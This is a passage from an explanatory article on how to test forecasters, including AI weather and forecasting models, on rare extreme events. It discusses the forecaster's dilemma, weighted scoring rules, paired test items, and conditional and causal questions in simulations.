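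Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) name this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. If people judge forecasters only after a disaster, a forecaster has to choose between stating the true probability and looking good. They cite the earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. In 2012, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after a trial over the failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. A scientist who fears a trial for missing an earthquake, but no penalty for a false alarm, has a reason to exaggerate the risk.

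Counting exceptions more heavily has the same effect in a milder form. If the true chance of a flood is p and each flood day counts k times, the forecast with the best expected Brier score is

kp / (kp + 1 − p).

If the true chance of a flood is 10% and each flood day counts nine times, a forecast of 50% scores best. As the weight k on flood days grows, the best-scoring forecast approaches 100%, which is also the best-scoring forecast when only flood days count.

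The dilemma is most severe when events are hard to predict. In a simulation, Lerch and colleagues drew outcomes from a bell curve with a variance of 1. Even the best forecaster could know in advance only the part of each outcome that accounted for a third of that variance. An "extremist" had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error was ten times as large as the best forecaster's (6.96 against 0.67), but on the highest 5% of outcomes it was smaller (1.61 against 2.12). An outcome that high usually owes much to luck, so even the best forecast tends to be too low. When outcomes were much more predictable, the best forecaster did better on the extreme cases too.

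### Choosing cases by what was known beforehand

In the flood example, scoring only the rainy days ranks the three forecasters sensibly, because anyone could have picked out those days before knowing whether the river would flood. Another safe method is to group cases by forecast. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) illustrates this with supermarket sales. Nobody predicts negative sales, so items that sold nothing on a given day all had forecasts above zero, and grouping by outcome makes even a perfect forecaster seem too optimistic. To avoid this, an evaluator can group all the items with a forecast of five sales and check whether they sold five on average.

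Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and repeated their comparison on cases where both HRES and the AI model GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better, which supports their conclusion, but this second comparison leaves out every record that only one of the models predicted.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) instead kept all the cases, including those where the temperature did not beat the 1979–2017 record. They examined the probability that each forecast gave to beating it. They compared two newer AI models, which produce many possible outcomes, with 50 runs of a physics-based model. They also tested the physics-based forecasts with a statistical correction for past errors. The first and last columns cover forecasts three days ahead, and the middle column covers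 forecasts from half a day to five days ahead.

| Forecast | Skill over the physics-based runs, by Brier score | Share of records hotter than every forecast outcome | Records observed for each one predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| Physics-based, uncorrected | 0% | 39–45% | 1.48 |

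The corrected physics-based forecast is a real example of the dilemma. It misses as few records as the AI models do, partly because it predicts about 39% more records than occur (1/0.72). It does worse than both AI models on the Brier score, which also counts false alarms.

Wessel and colleagues argue that the earlier comparison was unfair. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested are designed to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is seldom extreme, while HRES is a single run that can reach a record. This would explain why those AI models forecast too few records, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES was more accurate when records occurred. Suppose a day is equally likely to reach 30 °C or 40 °C. On the days that reach 40 °C, a forecast of the average, 35 °C, has a squared error of 25. A run that picks one of the two temperatures at random has an average squared error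 of (0 + 100)/2 = 50. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information or a tendency to forecast too much heat, which suited the selected cases.

The answer also depends on what counts as a record. Wessel and colleagues used two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022. One had 795,818 heat records and the other 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI models clearly did better on the first reconstruction but lost some comparisons on the second. They also did better when tested against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, with 7% to 10% better Brier scores when forecasting records three days ahead. The study covers only heat in a single year, so it doesn't overturn the findings on cold and wind.

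Lee and colleagues also chose their rare-event questions without using a particular outcome. They took events that occurred in at least one replay but in no more than 5% of replays. In Freeciv, the average true chance of these events was 2%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%.

Even this method uses information that the forecasters lacked, because the replays start from the full saved game and the models read only a report on it. Suppose 100 wars each look 10% likely from the report, but the replays show that 90 of them have a 2% chance and 10 have an 82% chance. The rare-event set would include only the 90, so a forecaster who reasonably said 10% for all 100 would seem to overestimate the risk fivefold. This may explain part of the models' overestimates, but probably not all, because the base rate from other games had the same disadvantage and only 9 of the 24 models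 beat it.

### Scoring rules weighted towards extremes

A weighted scoring rule can emphasise extremes without dropping the ordinary days. For a river, a tester can choose several flood levels, such as 5, 6 and 7 metres, calculate a Brier score for whether the river will exceed each one, and add up the scores. Forecasts that differ only in how they spread probability among levels below 5 metres get the same total. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score integrates the Brier score over all levels above a threshold instead of adding up scores for a few.

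Suppose the true chances of exceeding the three levels are 20%, 10% and 5%.

| Forecast for the three levels | River reaches 6.3 metres | River stays below 5 metres | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 20%, 10%, 5% | 1.45 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Alarmist: 90%, 80%, 70% | 0.54 | 1.94 | 1.70 |

The alarmist still scores better when the flood comes, but scores worse on other days because of its false alarms. Unlike counting flood days nine times, this rule gives extra weight to river levels, which someone can choose in advance, rather than to days picked by their outcome.

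When Lerch and colleagues applied such a rule to their simulation, the extremist scored 0.575 and the best forecaster 0.018. However, a forecaster who knew only the long-run distribution scored 0.019. The unweighted score separated the best forecaster (0.46) from this one (0.57) much more clearly. In some of their other simulations, unweighted scores were at least as good at detecting the better forecaster, so a test that concentrates on extremes may need a larger sample.

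Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, used the weighted score to compare HRES with three AI models that Zhang and colleagues had also tested. They first turned each model's single predicted value into probabilities, based on what had happened when the model made similar predictions. If a model predicts 34 °C before days that reach 37 °C, this step corrects the error, much as reading Finley's "favourable" as a 28% chance made his tornado forecasts look better.

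After this conversion, GraphCast and Fuxi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, and the rankings hardly changed even at record levels. Biegert and colleagues used the test's own outcomes for the conversion, so their scores measure how much information the forecasts contained, which may be more than a user could have extracted at the time. The AI forecasts in the earlier study may therefore have contained useful information about coming records even though the predicted temperatures were too low. Someone who uses predicted temperatures without correcting them still has reason to prefer HRES.

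### Pairs with opposite answers

Another design keeps the usual answer from helping by pairing similar items that have different answers. In an earlier dataset of questions about pictures, answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time. For *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2017), Goyal and colleagues therefore asked workers to find, for each picture and question, a similar picture for which the same question had a different answer. A system that ignores the pictures gives the same answer both times, so it can get at most one of the two right.

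It helps to count a pair as correct only if both answers are correct. A system that can solve 40% of the pairs and gives the same answer to every question in the rest gets 70% of the individual questions right but only 40% of the pairs.

Pairing can introduce its own artefacts. Workers could not find a suitable second picture for some questions, so those questions kept their old imbalance. The workers may also have preferred obvious contrasts, and a system could learn from these which answers usually go together.

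Balanced pairs also have a different base rate from the real world. If half the payments in a test are fraudulent, 98% of the payments the bank's filter flags are fraudulent (90 out of 92). In ordinary use, only 4.3% of the payments it flags are fraudulent. A developer who set the bank's rules using the balanced test would block far too many customers.

Pairs cause a more serious problem in forecasting. Paleka and colleagues discuss a partial remedy in which researchers alter news questions so that the answer becomes "no". For example, the Detroit question about a body in a trash can could be paired with one about another block. A sensible forecaster would give each about a 1% chance and get an average Brier score of (0.99² + 0.01²)/2 = 0.49. Someone who said 50% for both would get 0.25, a better score. This is the forecaster's dilemma again, since the first question is in the test only because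 the event happened.

Pictures avoid this problem because the answer is visible in them, so a system that sees a flood in a photograph doesn't need to consider how rare floods are. For news, a safer method is to write both questions before the event and keep them whatever happens. If the questions have already been made from news, researchers could instead ask which of the two events is more likely. This doesn't penalise a forecaster for knowing that both are rare, but altered details may still look invented and give away the answer.

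### Conditional and causal forecasts

Someone deciding on a policy wants to know what it would change. A forecaster who knows only the usual outcome will predict the same thing with or without the policy, so the natural baseline is a prediction of no effect, as in the household policy tasks of Huang and colleagues. Scoring the predicted difference matters because ordinary scores barely change when a forecast misses a small effect. If a policy doubles a risk from 2% to 4%, forecasting 2% instead of 4% adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score.

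Conditional questions, about how likely an outcome is when something else happens, are easy to confuse with causal questions, about what would change if someone made that thing happen. Alexander uses the example of whether an election result affects the economy. Suppose that 40 of 100 possible elections take place during a slump, and that the opposition wins 30 of these and 20 of the other 60. Whoever wins, a slump leads to a bad economy the following year 80% of the time, and without a slump the chance is 10%.

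The economy is then bad after (24 + 2)/50 = 52% of opposition wins and after (8 + 4)/50 = 24% of government wins. A forecaster who gives these figures has answered the conditional question perfectly, even though the winner has no effect on the economy. Comparing elections that start from the same conditions would reveal this. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could include many such conditions in a forecast, which would be impractical for people.

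The Forecasting Research Institute used Freeciv because a saved game can be replayed to see what would have happened if an event had gone the other way, which is impossible with a real election. According to Alexander, models had done worse on the institute's earlier conditional questions, apparently because they did not entirely understand the idea of a conditional.

In an earlier, June 2026 version of *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) changed a civilisation's government or gave it 500 gold, then continued the game. As a control, they gave Claude Opus 4.5 a conditional sentence that changed nothing, and its Brier score stayed almost the same (0.165 against 0.169). With a real change of government, the score was 0.360. So the model was responding to more than the conditional wording, but this doesn't show that it predicted the effect well.

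The November version tested models on conditional questions on a larger scale. Models forecast an event, then received one fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilisation had lost three cities, and forecast the event again. The correct answer was the event's frequency in the replays where that fact was true. The table gives the average squared error over 400 such questions.

| Forecast | Squared error |
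|---|---|
| Average of the models, after learning the fact | 0.119 |
| Base rate from other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 |
| True probability before the fact, ignoring the fact | 0.015 |

No model beat the base rate. The last row shows that someone who knew the original probability and ignored the new fact would have done far better than the models, so most of their error cannot come from misunderstanding the fact. Their forecasts were already poor before they learned it. When the fact mattered, they usually moved in the right direction (86% to 94% of the time) but by the wrong amount, so on average their second forecasts were no better than their first. Scoring the size of the change separately from the starting forecast would be a more informative test of conditional reasoning.

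These Freeciv questions were conditional, not causal. Lee and colleagues tested causal questions with a simulated epidemic in four regions of 5,000 people each. The models received data from the first 20 days and predicted new infections over the following weeks, with 25%, 50% or 90% of people vaccinated on day 21. All 23 models in the analysis did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine.

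That baseline is weak because a forecaster can beat it just by knowing that vaccines reduce infections. In the most infectious region, each infected person would infect about 3.9 others at the start of an epidemic. The vaccine blocks 95% of infections, so vaccinating 90% of people lowers this number to 3.9 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.57, and the outbreak dies out. At 25% coverage the number is still about 3, so the forecaster has to work out how far the epidemic will spread. The models' errors were largest at 25% coverage. A standard set of epidemic equations would be a stronger baseline. When there was no vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat such equations.

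It is also unclear how far these results apply outside simulations. Models that did well across the three simulated worlds also tended to do well on FutureEval, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation with ForecastBench was only 0.37. But the models set their 75th percentiles too low in both simulated and real data. In Freeciv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the 75th percentile 56% of the time, when this should happen at most 25% of the time. For historical measles outbreaks in the United States, the figure was 82% at 20 weeks.

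### Which design for which purpose

The best design depends on what someone plans to do with the result.

| Purpose | Suitable design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a warning system | All cases, scored by the cost of decisions or with extra weight on extreme levels | Few cases may be informative |
| Compare forecasters in risky conditions | Cases chosen by what was known beforehand | May leave out surprises in ordinary conditions |
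| Check that a system uses the picture or text it receives | Pairs with opposite answers | Base rates differ from those in real use |
| Predict the effects of a policy | Simulations with and without the policy, or randomised experiments | Simulations are simplified, and experiments are often impractical |
| Find out how a system fails | Exceptions chosen by outcome | Cannot fairly rank systems |

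Given the last row, tests that count only exceptions still have a legitimate use. Errors that grow with the margin by which a heat record is broken are worth a developer's attention, even if the same cases can't show which model is best. Similarly, a town could study every flood that its forecaster missed, but before hiring a replacement who predicts floods more often, it should check how many of that person's warnings were false alarms.
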